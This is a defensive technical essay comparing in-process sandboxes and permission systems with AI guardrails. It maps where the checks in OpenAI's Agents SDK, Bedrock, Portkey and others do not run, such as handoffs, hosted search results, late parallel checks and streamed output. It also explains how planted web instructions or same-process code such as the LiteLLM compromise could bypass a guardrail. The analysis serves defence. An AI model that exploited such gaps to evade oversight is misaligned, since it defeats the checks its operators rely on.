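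Figma's new sandbox still ran in the same process as the editor, but Figma had removed the route by which one object led to another. Its experience suggests that an in-process sandbox doesn't have to fail the way pysandbox did. WebAssembly still doesn't guarantee security. Pyodide is CPython compiled to WebAssembly, and Underhill (2026) reported at DEF CON 34 that it had sandbox flaws that affected seven products and could expose host resources. The functions that connect an interpreter to its surroundings still need as much care as Figma's log function did.

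### Object capabilities

In the object-capability designs that Miller, Yee and Shapiro defended in 2003, what code can do depends on which objects it can reach. In the notation above, the language must ensure that R(S) starts out harmless and grows only when other code passes S a reference. Mark Miller developed the approach further in his doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006).

Existing languages are hard to convert to a capability model. Coghlan mentioned that Brett Cannon, another Python developer, had explored one for Python, but it did not become part of the language. Google's Caja translated third-party JavaScript into a safer form, so that a web page could include it and control what the code could access. Google later stopped maintaining Caja and archived it in 2021.

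The Realms shim came from the same school of thought, and its bugs show how difficult a conversion is. The core of its evaluator was only eight lines long, yet *Realms-shim Security Updates* (Warner, 2019) described four security-critical bugs in the shim and a related library. Two more followed in October, one of which could be exploited only in Microsoft's Edge browser because of a bug in its JavaScript engine. XmiliaH, who later maintained vm2, was among those who reported escapes.

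Warner (2019), in *Realms and Evaluator Shim Security*, traced the problem to JavaScript's standard objects, such as those for lists and functions. The shim kept one set for the application and another for the sandbox. The application's set could be modified and gave access to all of the program's powers, so none of its objects could be allowed into the sandbox. Only simple values such as numbers and text were safe to exchange. A general layer of proxies could have handled the rest, but Warner thought it would need very careful rules and more code than seemed appropriate.

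Agoric retired the shim, with some newly reported escapes unfixed, and moved to a design with a single set of standard objects. The application freezes these objects at start-up, before any untrusted code loads, so that nobody can alter them. It also removes the paths from them to anything powerful. Each piece of untrusted code then runs in its own compartment, with only the powers the application gives it. This approach, now called Hardened JavaScript, leaves an attacker far fewer ways to escape, because standard objects can safely cross the boundary.

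Programmers have to accept some discipline in return:

- Any code that changes the standard objects, for instance to add a missing feature on an older platform, must run before the freeze, and everyone has to trust it.
- An object that trusted code passes out needs freezing too, or the recipient can modify it.
- Trusted code cannot assume that an argument is what it appears to be. Something that looks like a list may have methods that an attacker wrote, so the code has to copy the contents into a real list first.

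One of the October bugs occurred because developers didn't follow the last of these habits in code whose inputs they thought no untrusted caller could influence. Warner expected the rules to be fewer and easier to follow in the frozen design.

In the vm2 discussion, one user reported moving successfully to Endo, an implementation of Hardened JavaScript. This report is weak evidence of how well the approach resists attack, but there are sound reasons to prefer it to blocking forbidden names.

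Capabilities also don't stop code from running forever or filling the computer's memory, and Figma accepted that a plugin might freeze its editor. *secure-eval-worker* (Collina, 2026), a tool for Node.js, combines the two approaches by running untrusted code in an isolated worker with resource limits and giving it authority only through functions that the application supplies.

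## Why did maintainers retire in-process security managers?

Stinner abandoned pysandbox because people kept escaping from it. Java's maintainers gave other reasons for retiring the Security Manager. They set them out in two JEPs, the proposals in which they justify major changes to Java. Mullan's JEP 411 (2021) marked the Security Manager for removal, and JEP 486, by Mullan and Buckley, permanently disabled it in Java 24. The main argument in both is that the Security Manager took a lot of work to maintain and hardly anyone used it. Neither discusses the exploits of the previous decade at length.

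The Security Manager was originally meant for applets, which were nearly gone by 2021. The maintainers had deprecated the applet interface in 2017, advising developers to stop using it, and Oracle dropped the browser plugin that ran applets in 2018. The Security Manager's other purpose was to limit the damage from accidental flaws in a program's own code, but Mullan thought it was almost impossible to use for that.

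### The cost of a feature that few people used

Java's Core Libraries Group had to design and audit each new part of the library as if the Security Manager were on, even though it was off by default. The checks extended into networking, databases, XML and graphics, and about 4,000 tests covered them. Auditing each permission separately was not enough, because permissions could interact. Mullan noted that some let a program perform a series of safe operations that together should have required a more powerful permission.

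Application developers also found policies hard to write. Suppose that the developer of a payroll program wants it to read files from one directory only. Granting permission to read that directory is not enough, because the program also writes files and opens network connections, and the Security Manager refuses whatever the policy doesn't list. The developer can't write a policy that allows everything except reading other files, so they have to find every sensitive operation that the program and its libraries perform. Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended listing what is allowed and refusing the rest, but writing that list for a large program is a lot of work.

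Stack inspection made the list of permissions longer, because every caller on the stack needed each one. If the payroll program used a charting library that kept a cache on disk, both needed permission to write to the cache, even if the program's own code never touched it. The library's author could prevent this by asserting the library's privilege, but granting all permissions was easier, and Mullan thought the rules for asserting privilege safely were far beyond the interest of most developers.

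Mullan also said that the permission checks were slow, often unacceptably so, and that this was the reason Java left them off by default. He gave no measurements. According to Mullan and Buckley, most of the few applications that enabled the Security Manager granted all permissions to their code. Those applications had the overhead of the checks but almost no protection from them.

The low adoption was partly a result of the design. Developers had little reason to prepare their libraries for a feature that was off by default, and Mullan acknowledged that they lacked tools to work out which permissions a program needed. The numbers suggest that very few people found this method worth the effort, though they don't prove that nobody wanted to restrict code inside a process. The maintainers had to do the same work however few people used the feature.

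### From deprecation to removal

The maintainers have retired the Security Manager in stages, and the last one is still to come.

| Release | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Java 17 | September 2021 | Warns anyone who enables the Security Manager |
| Java 18 | March 2022 | Stops programs from installing one while they run, unless the user allows it |
| Java 24 | March 2025 | Makes it impossible to enable |
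| Java 25 | September 2025 | Marks related permission classes for removal |
| Java 26 | March 2026 | Removes the applet interface |
| Java 27 | September 2026 | Has no major change that removes the remaining class |

The warnings in Java 17 caused little discussion, which Mullan and Buckley took as a sign that the Security Manager was almost completely irrelevant to current developers. Several established projects, including the web server Tomcat and the build tool Ant, dropped support for it. The lack of discussion is weaker evidence than the dropped support, because users who depended on the Security Manager could stay on an older version of Java, where it still works.

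Mullan (2024) announced in *Integrated* on 12 November that the code for JEP 486 had gone into Java. About 95 percent of the changes were to tests and the library's specification. The maintainers expected to delete over 50,000 lines in all, including tests.

The maintainers also had to decide what the leftover check methods should do when old code called them. If the methods had always succeeded, an application could have run insecurely without anyone noticing, so the maintainers made them fail closed by always denying permission. Java also will not start if someone tries to switch the Security Manager on. Most libraries, however, first test whether a security manager is present. If there is none, they skip the check and run as before.

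A few other features had relied on the Security Manager for safety. One let a Java program download and run code from another computer, and worked only with the Security Manager enabled. That feature is gone too, according to Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled*. Another lets documents that transform XML contain Java code, and Java used to disable it when the Security Manager was enabled. Mullan and Buckley planned to disable it by default in a later release.

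OpenJDK's *Deprecate security permission classes for removal* covers Java 25's clean-up of permission classes that no longer had a use. Java 27 came out on 15 September 2026. Inside Java's *The Arrival of Java 27!* (2026) lists nine major enhancements, none of which removes the SecurityManager class itself. The reference page *Class SecurityManager* describes it as an empty remnant with no replacement, and Oracle still promises to remove it in a future release.

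### How applications used the Security Manager

The maintainers' claim that the Security Manager was little used, and used carelessly, rests mainly on their own experience. Independent evidence comes from Coker, Maass and colleagues, who presented *Evaluating the Flexibility of the Java Sandbox* at the security conference ACSAC in 2015. They studied open-source applications that interacted with the Security Manager, taken from GitHub and the Qualitas Corpus, a research collection of Java programs. They read the source code, watched some of the programs run, and compared the applications with published exploits for Java 7.

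Researchers found that developers regularly misunderstood or misused the security mechanisms. Some applications set up a security manager that the researchers called "defenseless" because its policy granted permissions that would let restricted code switch the manager off or get around it. Others used the manager for non-security purposes, such as stopping a component from shutting down the whole program.

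The legitimate applications also used little of Java's flexibility. Coker and colleagues proposed two rules to limit it, one restricting changes to an active security manager and the other restricting how code could gain privileges. The rules stopped exploits in their tests without breaking the legitimate applications they tried. This suggests that a simpler and stricter Security Manager was still possible in 2015. Six years later, Mullan dismissed enhancing it as impractical.

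The sample supports the maintainers' view that developers who tried to use the Security Manager often got little security from it. Because it contained only programs that dealt with the Security Manager in some way, it can't show how rare those programs were.

### Microsoft's Code Access Security

Mullan pointed out that Microsoft had already given up the same idea in .NET, its counterpart to the Java platform. Microsoft shipped Code Access Security with the first version of the .NET Framework in 2002. Like Java 1.2, it assigned permissions to code based on the code's origin and signature, and enforced them by stack inspection.

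In 2010, version 4 of the .NET Framework stopped applying the machine-wide Code Access Security policy by default. Microsoft now warns in its documentation that Code Access Security is no longer a security boundary for partially trusted code, and advises against running code of unknown origin without other protection.

Microsoft left Code Access Security out of .NET Core, the redesigned platform it released in 2016. The company explained that privileges could be elevated in too many places in the framework and runtime for the mechanism to remain a boundary. It also said the mechanism complicated the implementation and could affect the correctness and speed of applications that never used it. Microsoft recommended containers, virtual machines and separate user accounts instead. In 2020, it marked most of the mechanism's remaining classes as obsolete in .NET 5, the successor to .NET Core.

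Microsoft and Java's maintainers reached the same decision, but Microsoft said openly that the boundary did not hold, while Java's maintainers mostly stressed the burden it imposed. The two platforms also differed in how they treated code that still called the old security functions. In .NET Core, most of these calls had no effect, so a program that relied on them could run without its restrictions.

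### Objections from plugin hosts and advocates of least privilege

Containers and similar tools restrict a whole process, so they cannot give a plugin fewer rights than its host program unless the plugin runs in its own process. In *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*, Firmstone based his objection on the principle of least privilege, which the Security Manager had applied to separate pieces of code.

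The strongest practical example comes from Elasticsearch, a search engine written in Java. In December 2021, three months after Java 17 appeared, a flaw called Log4Shell became public in Log4j, a widely used logging library. In a vulnerable program, hostile text in a log message could make the library load and run an attacker's code. Elastic, which develops Elasticsearch, reported that supported versions of the search engine were not open to this kind of code execution on recent versions of Java, and credited the Security Manager.

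This was an accidental flaw in a trusted library, the case that Mullan thought almost impossible to address. But Elastic was one of the few organisations that Mullan named as shipping a policy to restrict its own application. Elastic's experience shows that the Security Manager could work for a team willing to maintain such a policy, but it is little evidence of how useful the Security Manager was to the many developers who weren't.

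NetBeans, a program for writing software, needed less protection. Its plugins run in its own process, so a plugin that calls Java's exit function shuts down the entire program and closes whatever the user has open. NetBeans installed a custom security manager that allowed most requests but refused that one. This guarded against mistakes by plugin authors who had not expected their code to run inside another program, rather than against attackers.

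### Why OpenJDK declined to add interception points

In 2021 Mullan expected to provide new functions for a few narrow uses of the Security Manager, such as blocking code from exiting the JVM. The maintainers then designed, prototyped and evaluated several ways for an application to intercept calls to Java's library, but by 2024 they had decided against all of them.

Mullan and Buckley explained that the intended uses were too broad and the requirements too vague. Applications wanted to intercept different calls for different reasons, and the maintainers would have had to keep each interception point working indefinitely. Mullan had already foreseen arguments about which checks to keep. In JEP 411 he considered keeping the checks for applications that only wanted to log or veto operations. He thought a check on the exit function might be worth keeping, but was less sure about one on reading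 a configuration setting.

Interception would not have been a security feature either. Mullan and Buckley wrote that truly malicious code has "innumerable ways" to bypass it. It may still be useful for preventing mistakes by non-malicious plugins, but the maintainers did not want to support it throughout the library for that purpose.

Loïc Mathieu, a developer, asked on a Java mailing list for a way to run a plugin inside a block of code that would forbid it to start other programs, shut down the host or open files outside a working directory. Buckley (2024), in *JEP proposed to target JDK 24*, replied that the maintainers regarded this as interception and referred him to the explanation in JEP 486. Mathieu's request was closer to a sandbox than NetBeans' single veto was, but JEP 486 had also ruled out a replacement for sandboxing.

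The maintainers suggested that application developers intercept calls themselves with a Java agent, a component that can alter a program's code while the program runs. Mullan and Buckley included an example agent of about 60 lines. As Java loads each of the application's classes, the agent replaces calls to the exit function with an error. It covers only that function, so developers who need more have to extend and maintain the agent themselves.

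### What Elasticsearch and OpenSearch built instead

Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, which Amazon split off from Elasticsearch in 2021, accept plugins and relied on the Security Manager. Each project replaced it with a Java agent in 2025.

Elastic's replacement, Entitlements, uses an agent to add a check to the beginning of sensitive functions in Java's library, such as those that open files, make network connections or start other programs. Each plugin comes with a policy file that lists what the plugin may do. When code calls one of the altered functions, Entitlements identifies the calling module and looks for a matching entry in its policy. If there is none, Entitlements raises an error before the operation happens.

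Entitlements checks only that one caller, not the intersection of permissions across the whole stack, so plugin authors no longer have to think about assertions. The simplification adds risk, since many of the exploits that Holzinger and colleagues studied abused a similar shortcut in Java's caller-sensitive methods. But those exploits began with hostile code already inside the process. Elastic presents Entitlements as defence in depth that limits what an attacker could do with a flaw in Elasticsearch or one of its plugins, and administrators are still supposed to install only plugins they trust.

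OpenSearch stayed closer to the old design. Its agent intercepts file access, network connections and attempts to shut down the process. It can read policies in the Security Manager's format, and it checks the permissions of each piece of code on the stack. The project concentrated on the operations a plugin could use to do the most damage, rather than reproducing every former check. It also recommended adding restrictions from systemd, the service manager on most Linux systems. These complement the agent, but they apply to OpenSearch as a whole and cannot distinguish one plugin from another.

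Both projects now do part of the work that Java's maintainers gave up. When a new version of Java adds another way to open a file, somebody has to notice it and add a check. To compile their list of sensitive functions, Elastic's developers wrote a tool that searched Java's library for calls to the Security Manager. Java 24 removed those calls, so developers can't use them as a guide in later versions.

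These teams still have a smaller task than OpenJDK had. Each team protects one application, knows what that application needs to do, and can forbid operations that other Java programs need. A policy for one search engine is also easier to test than a mechanism that has to work for every Java program.

### Audit hooks in Python and permissions in Node.js

Newer mechanisms in Python and Node.js also place checks inside the process, but their designers promise much less. In 2019 Python 3.8 introduced audit hooks, which Steve Dower proposed in *PEP 578*. An application can register a function, called a hook, that Python calls before certain operations, such as opening a file or making a network connection. The hook receives the operation's name and some details, and can record them or raise an error to stop the operation.

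A call to a Python audit hook resembles a call to Java's Security Manager, but Dower presented the hooks as a way to see what a program does. *PEP 578* explains why the proposal is not a sandbox and notes that earlier attempts to sandbox CPython had failed. Python's documentation warns that malicious code can easily disable or bypass a hook added from Python code. It advises installing security-sensitive hooks from C before the runtime starts, and removing or closely monitoring modules that can modify memory directly.

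An audit hook can still help detect an attack, even if it cannot withstand every one. If it sends its records to another machine immediately, an attacker who later disables it cannot erase what it has already reported.

Node.js added its permission model as an experiment in 2023 and later declared it stable. A user who turns the model on when starting a program can specify which files the program may read or write, and whether it may start other programs. The limits apply to the whole process, so they do not separate a plugin from its host. Node.js therefore avoids the hardest part of what the Security Manager attempted, which was working out whose code was responsible for a request.

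The Node.js documentation compares the permission model to a seat belt. The model is meant to stop trusted code from accidentally using files or other resources that the user has not allowed, but it offers no guarantee against malicious code. The documentation also lists gaps. For example, a program can follow a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) out of the directories it may use, and the limits don't apply to files that are already open.

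## Which model calls and agent actions does a guardrail check?

The makers of several AI guardrails, like the maintainers of Node.js, publish lists of what their checks don't cover. Readers can use these lists to look, without attacking anything, for incomplete mediation, where some messages never reach a check. The lists show only whether a check runs, and a check that examines every message may still misjudge some of them.

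A program that only answers questions can check the user's message and its own answer. An agent, in which a model works through a task in several steps and chooses which tools to use, needs checks in many more places.

### The OpenAI Guardrails client

To adopt OpenAI's Guardrails library, a developer swaps in its client for the ordinary one and supplies a file that lists the checks. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for Python describes three stages:

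1. Preflight checks run before the request goes to the model. They can, for example, mask personal details in the message.
2. Input checks run while the model is already working on the request. OpenAI's example is detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules.
3. Output checks run on the text that the model has written, for instance to check its facts.

The developer can leave out any of these stages. A file that lists only output checks is valid, but the customer's message then goes unchecked.

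OpenAI says on the library's home page that guardrails run automatically "on every API call". The Python guide lists three supported methods: `chat.completions.create` and `responses.create`, which generate answers, and `responses.parse`, which returns an answer in a fixed structure. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for TypeScript lists only the first two. Those two still cover a lot, because OpenAI calls the Responses interface the primary way to use its models.

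The ordinary OpenAI client also has separate methods for uploading files, for an older style of text completion and for embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Neither guide explains what happens when a program calls one of these methods on the replacement client. The client might refuse the call, but it seems more likely to pass it on unchecked, since a drop-in replacement that refused ordinary calls would break existing programs. A developer should assume that the checks cover only the named methods, and test any others that the program uses.

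Suppose the online shop's program turns each customer's message into an embedding to find the most relevant help page. If the checks don't cover embeddings, a credit card number in the message goes to OpenAI in full, even though a preflight check would have masked it if the program had asked a model to answer the message.

Even a supported method can send text that a check has already blocked. A chat program often sends the earlier conversation along with each new message. OpenAI warns that if the program adds a customer's message to that history before the checks have passed, a blocked message stays there and goes to the model again on every later turn. OpenAI advises adding the message only after the checks pass. The library can't enforce this, because the application manages the history.

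### Coverage rules in the Agents SDK

OpenAI's Agents SDK (software development kit) is a separate library for building agents. Each agent consists of a model, its instructions and a set of tools. One agent can pass the conversation to another, which OpenAI calls a handoff. For example, a shop might have one agent that greets customers and hands them off to others that handle deliveries or refunds.

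Developers can attach checks to agents and to tools. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, three rules determine when those checks run:

- An input check runs only for the first agent in the chain.
- An output check runs only for the agent that gives the final answer.
- A tool check runs only on the function tools that it is attached to.

A function tool is a function in the application's own code that the model can request. A check can block the call before the function runs or replace the result afterwards. Hosted tools, such as web search, file search and image generation, run on OpenAI's servers. The SDK also has built-in tools that operate a computer, run commands or edit files. OpenAI states that neither hosted nor built-in tools go through the tool checks.

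Handoffs are another exception. The SDK presents a handoff to the model as something like a tool, but OpenAI's *ガードレール*, the Japanese edition of the SDK's guide, explains that the SDK runs the handoff through a separate path without tool checks. A developer can let one agent call another as if it were a tool, but the SDK does not currently offer a direct way to attach tool checks to such a call.

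OpenAI chose these rules because it designed input checks for what the user writes, and because different agents often need different checks. Checks that use their own model also cost money. In an example in the TypeScript guide, checking the message "Hello!" uses 425 tokens, the small units of text by which providers usually charge. Repeating every check at every step of a long task would be slow and expensive.

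Add-ons for the SDK can have the same gaps. Arcjet, a security company, sells one that lets a security team set rules for tool calls. Arcjet reviewed OpenAI's public documentation on 25 September 2026 and concluded that neither OpenAI's tool checks nor Arcjet's own product covers hosted tools or handoffs. Arcjet has an interest in pointing out OpenAI's gaps because it sells an alternative, but it had less reason to exaggerate its own. The gaps overlap because Arcjet's product works only where the SDK runs a function tool. Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard* shows that the product wraps the SDK's method for calling a function tool in JavaScript and adds an entry to the tool's list of input checks in Python.

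### Six crossings in one request

The following example applies these rules to a single request at a shop with two agents. Agent A receives customers and works out what they need, and agent B deals with faulty goods. Such arrangements are common. In an OpenAI tutorial, for example, a triage agent for a private equity firm hands queries to specialists.

The shop's developer has attached an input check to A, an output check to B, and a tool check to the function that looks up orders. A customer writes that a kettle leaks and asks whether the manufacturer has recalled it. A hands the conversation to B. B looks up the order, uses OpenAI's hosted web search to find a recall notice, and answers the customer. Text crosses from one part of the system to another at six points where a check might be useful:

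| Crossing | Does a check run? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The customer's message goes to A | Yes | A is the first agent and has an input check |
| 2. A hands the conversation to B | No | A doesn't give the final answer, B isn't the first agent, and tool checks don't apply to handoffs |
| 3. B calls the function that looks up orders | Yes | The function has a tool check |
| 4. B sends a query to the hosted search | No | Tool checks don't apply to hosted tools |
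| 5. The search result goes to B | No | Tool checks don't apply to hosted tools, and input checks run only on the user's input |
| 6. B's final answer goes to the customer | Yes | B gives the final answer and has an output check |

The documented rules cover three of the six crossings, leaving the handoff, the search query and the search result unchecked. A's mistakes can pass to B in the handoff. The search query can carry a customer's personal details out of the company. The search result is probably the most serious gap, because B can read instructions that somebody has planted on a web page.

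The output check on B gives some protection against planted instructions, since it can stop B from repeating them to the customer. But it runs at the end, after any tool calls B made because of those instructions.

The "yes" entries depend on where the developer put the checks. If only A had an output check, the final answer would have gone unchecked, because B wrote it. If A answers a simple question itself, B's output check never runs. The shop needs an output check on every agent that might finish a conversation and an input check on every agent that might start one.

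This is incomplete mediation by Saltzer and Schroeder's definition, but it differs from the gaps in early Java. HotJava's missing check on incoming connections was an oversight that researchers had to discover, while OpenAI chose its rules and published them. Developers who have read the rules can plan around the gaps, but others may not notice them, because the program runs normally when a call or action goes unchecked.

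### Checks that finish after the action

A guardrail can check a model call or agent action and still finish too late to prevent harm. By default, OpenAI's Agents SDK starts an input check at the same time as the agent to reduce the user's wait. If the check finds a problem, the SDK raises an error and stops the agent, but OpenAI warns that the model may already have used tokens or run tools.

In a hypothetical example, a customer tricks the shop's agent into granting a refund, and the input check takes 900 milliseconds to detect the trick. Meanwhile, the model takes 600 milliseconds to request the refund, and the refund function takes another 100 to send the money. The check raises its error 200 milliseconds after the money has gone, so the error prevents further steps but doesn't bring the money back.

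Let C be the time that the check needs and let A be the time from the agent's start until it completes its first action. The two ways of running the check then compare as follows:

| Mode | Can the action come before the verdict? | Time until both are finished, if the check passes |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel (the default) | Yes, whenever A is less than C | The larger of A and C, here 900 milliseconds |
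| Blocking | No | A + C, here 1,600 milliseconds |

A developer can switch to blocking mode with a single setting. OpenAI recommends this when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and recommends parallel mode when speed matters more. Parallel mode is reasonable for an agent that can only look things up. It is much harder to justify for an agent that can send money or delete records, and its developer has to know that the default is unsuitable.

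The Guardrails client also runs its input stage in parallel with the model. A late verdict does less damage there if the request only asks for text, because the client can still withhold the answer. But by then the provider has already received the message, so a check meant to keep card numbers inside the company belongs in the preflight stage.

Garfinkel (2003) and Watson (2007) found a similar gap between check and use in system-call wrappers, which examine a program's requests to the operating system.

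### Streamed answers

Many chat programs stream answers, displaying the text while the model is still generating it. An output check needs some text to work on, so the developer has to decide whether to show users that text before the check finishes.

By default, the Guardrails client finishes all the checks before it releases any of the answer, so the user has to wait. If the developer turns on streaming, the client sends text to the user immediately while the output checks run. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* says that forbidden content "may briefly appear" before a check stops it. A program can clear the text from the screen, but the user may already have read it.

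Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a compromise in Bedrock, its service for running AI models. By default, Bedrock's guardrails hold back one or more chunks of the answer, check them and then send them on, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026). Developers can choose an asynchronous mode instead. Checking in chunks shortens the wait, but a check on a small piece of text may miss something that is objectionable only in context.

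NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, also lets developers set the size of the chunks and how much context goes with them. The example configuration in NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* turns on an option called `stream_first`. NVIDIA says the main purpose of streaming is to reduce the time until the user sees the first text.

Portkey's gateway favours speed the most. It sends the entire answer to the application before running the output checks on the full text, then sends the verdict in one extra chunk. Portkey's *Handle streaming output guardrails for client-side decisions* describes these results as informational, because the gateway doesn't block the answer or try again. The application has to do that itself, and it receives the verdict only if the developer has changed a setting that hides the extra chunk by default.

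### Checks around tools in other products

Amazon Bedrock's guardrails check the prompt before each model call and the response after it, and an organisation can make them compulsory for a whole AWS account. But AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* says that these guardrails do not check the values an agent passes to its tools, nor do they check the data the tools return before it reaches the model.

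AWS proposes to fill the gap with hooks in Strands, its library for building agents. These hooks are similar to Python's audit hooks. One checks incoming messages before the agent starts, another checks the inputs to each tool before it runs, and the third checks the tool's result. Each hook runs in the application's process and sends the text to Bedrock, which evaluates it outside that process.

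In the kettle example, these hooks would cover more than OpenAI's tool checks do. AWS's sample agent searches the web with an ordinary function in the application, so the hooks can examine both the query and the result. A single set of hooks also applies to all the agent's tools unless the developer limits it to a list. This default is safer than attaching a check to each tool separately, because any new tool gets the check automatically. If the developer supplies a list, a new tool goes unchecked until somebody adds it.

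The sample code checks less than AWS describes. AWS presents the first hook as a check on user messages, data from other agents and retrieved documents, but the code examines only the text of the most recent message with the user role. The tool hook checks plain-text values and skips numbers, so it would ignore a refund amount. AWS suggests adding simpler local rules for particular tools, which could include a limit on refunds. A developer who copied the sample without adding such rules could easily believe that it checked more than it does.

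Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes the toolkit as a way to control a model's input and output. To cover agents' tool calls as well, Red Hat connects it to a gateway for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI systems to tools and data. The developer writes the rules once, and the gateway applies them to the tool calls that pass through it.

A check outside the process can be incomplete too. Portkey, which offers a gateway, lists the parts of its service that run no guardrails, including those for audio, images, files and batches of requests. Where input checks do run, they don't evaluate images, and they evaluate only the last message in a request, so that request's checks would skip an instruction planted in an earlier message. Cloudflare's gateway checks both prompts and responses for models that generate text. If it can't identify the type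 of model, it checks only the prompt, according to Cloudflare's *Supported model types*.

These products all have gaps because their makers wrote the checks for text that a program can easily extract from a request or an answer. Speech, pictures, numbers and tools that run on another company's servers all need extra work, and each maker has done a different part of it. Portkey's list of exclusions is more useful to developers than OpenAI's list of supported methods because it leaves them less to guess.

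### Put the check next to the effect

OpenAI's remedy for the gaps between agents is to "put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect." A side effect here is a change outside the conversation, such as a refund or a deleted file. For the shop's refund tool, this could look as follows:

```
function issue_refund(order, amount):
    if amount > order.price_paid:
        return "Refused: the refund is larger than the price paid."
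    return payment_service.refund(order, amount)
```

Every call to `issue_refund` now has to pass the test before the payment service receives it, regardless of which agent requests the refund, whether a handoff came first, or what prompted the model to make the call. For the same reason, Java's designers put the call to the security manager inside the library function that opens a file.

This arrangement also reduces the timing problem, because the test runs before the payment in the same function and so can't finish after the money has been sent. An input check that runs in parallel can still be useful, for example by stopping a conversation early, but the shop no longer relies on it to prevent an excessive refund.

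A tool check from the Agents SDK gives much of this protection because it is attached to the tool. It runs when the SDK calls the tool for an agent, but not when another part of the application calls the underlying function directly. A check inside the function runs in both cases. Neither check covers a second function that contacts the payment service by itself, so the developer still has to find every code path that can move money, which is manageable in a single shop.

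The SDK can pause and ask a person about actions that a simple rule can't judge. It records the proposed call without running it, and continues only after the application approves or rejects it. OpenAI says the pause also works after a handoff, or when one agent has called another as a tool. Approvals therefore cover some actions that the input and output checks of individual agents do not.

For authorised security testing, where an agent may attack only agreed targets, OpenAI advises developers to compare each proposed action with the written terms of the test, including the target and permitted dates. Doubtful or high-risk actions wait for a person's approval. OpenAI also recommends independent limits on file and network access, so the check next to the tool isn't the only barrier.

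Hosted tools are harder to check, because the developer can't put a check inside a search that runs on OpenAI's servers. The developer could instead write a function tool that calls a search service, and attach checks to the query and the result. The shop would then have to build and maintain a search tool that OpenAI already provides.

A check next to a tool may also lack the information to judge a call. The refund function can compare an amount with a price, but it can't determine whether the customer asked for the refund or text on a web page caused the model to issue it. The Python version of OpenAI's Guardrails library tests for this before and after each tool call by checking whether the action fits what the user asked for. The library runs its other checks, including the one for jailbreaks, only on the agent's input and output.

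## What can code in the same process do to a guardrail?

Other code in the shop's process can usually bypass the refund function and the test inside it by calling the payment service directly. The guardrail around the model has the same weakness, because the wrapper, the unwrapped model client and the model provider's API key are normally all in the same process.

Code that runs in the process can generally reach all three. It can call the client without the wrapper, or read the key and send its own requests to the provider. In Python and JavaScript it can often change the wrapper too, because these languages let one part of a program replace another part's functions while the program runs. Testing tools do this routinely, for example to replace a real payment service with a fake one. Hostile code could replace the wrapper with one that approves every message, and the shop's assistant would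 seem to work as usual.

Anderson required a checking mechanism to be tamper-proof. A wrapper can be tamper-proof against customers who only send messages, but not against other code in its own process.

### Why text alone can't reach the key

The shop's program treats a customer's message as data, so the message cannot read the key or replace the wrapper by itself, however it is worded. It becomes dangerous when something executes it as code or acts on it. For example, if the assistant has a tool for reading files, planted instructions could lead the model to request the settings file that contains the key. The tool would then read the file on the attacker's behalf, a problem known as a confused deputy.

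The five sources of trouble therefore differ a great deal in what they can do to a guardrail:

| Source of trouble | Can it reach the wrapper, the client and the key? |
|---|---|
| Hostile text from a user | Only if something executes it or acts on it |
| Hostile text in retrieved content | Only if something executes it or acts on it |
| Code that a model writes | Yes, if the application runs it in the same process and fails to confine it |
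| A developer who skips the wrapper | Yes, as part of the job |
| A compromised dependency | Yes |

### The LiteLLM package compromise

LiteLLM is a popular Python library that lets a program call models from many providers through one interface. On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious releases of it on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python libraries. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code looked for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and keys for logging in to other machines. Environment variables are named settings that a process receives when it starts, and many applications keep their AI provider's key in one. The code encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's but belonged to somebody else.

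The Python advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), adds that the code ran when a program imported any part of the library, even if the program never called a model. The code also tried to get access tokens from the cloud provider's internal service, which issues them to software on the machine. The advisory told users to assume that every credential available to LiteLLM had leaked, and to replace them all.

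The malicious code read files and settings with the same permissions as the rest of the application, as any other dependency could have, so it did not have to escape from anything. It did not target a guardrail. Any guardrail in an affected application would have had nothing to examine, because the stolen data left in an ordinary web request rather than in a message to a model.

Moving the guardrail into a separate process would not have protected the login keys, because they are files on disk that any program running under the same user account can normally read.

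LiteLLM said that PyPI quarantined the malicious releases after about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, and over 119,000 downloads. The longer time fits the download count better, because at the library's usual rate of about 1,700 installs per minute, 40 minutes would have produced only about 68,000 installs across all versions. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installs fetched the newest version. Users who had pinned an older version, so that their tools installed exactly that one, did not get the malicious code. Pinning reduces the chance of installing a malicious release, but does not limit what the release can do once installed.

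The attacker probably got in through the same kind of weakness. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), traced the incident to Trivy, a security scanner that checked LiteLLM's code before each release. All the steps of the release process shared one environment, and its environment variables included the passwords for publishing new versions. The scanner didn't need those passwords, but a compromised copy of it could read them. Dholakia and Jaff decided to run tests, scans and publishing in separate environments and to switch to short-lived credentials.

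A guardrail library can also bring in hostile code. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of guardrails-ai, a Python library for checking what goes into and comes out of models. Security researchers identified it within about two hours, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-45758*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The maintainers found no evidence that anyone had taken user data through their own systems, but code on a user's machine can send data straight to an attacker. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) attributes the release to a worm that stole credentials and used them to infect every other package it could. The worm may therefore have reached guardrails-ai without targeting guardrails in particular. Even so, a team that installs a guardrail library adds another dependency with the full powers of the process.

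### Checks that administrators write

An organisation can also run LiteLLM as a server that acts as a gateway for its model requests. Administrators can add their own guardrails by writing short Python functions. Each function receives the text of a request or an answer and can allow, block, flag or change it. One example in LiteLLM's *Custom Code Guardrail* blocks messages that contain a US social security number.

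With this feature, the guardrail is the code that needs to be confined. LiteLLM's developers filtered the text of the submitted Python code and then ran it in the server's process. Someone who writes a check for social security numbers doesn't need the organisation's provider keys, yet the sample configuration loads one from the server's environment.

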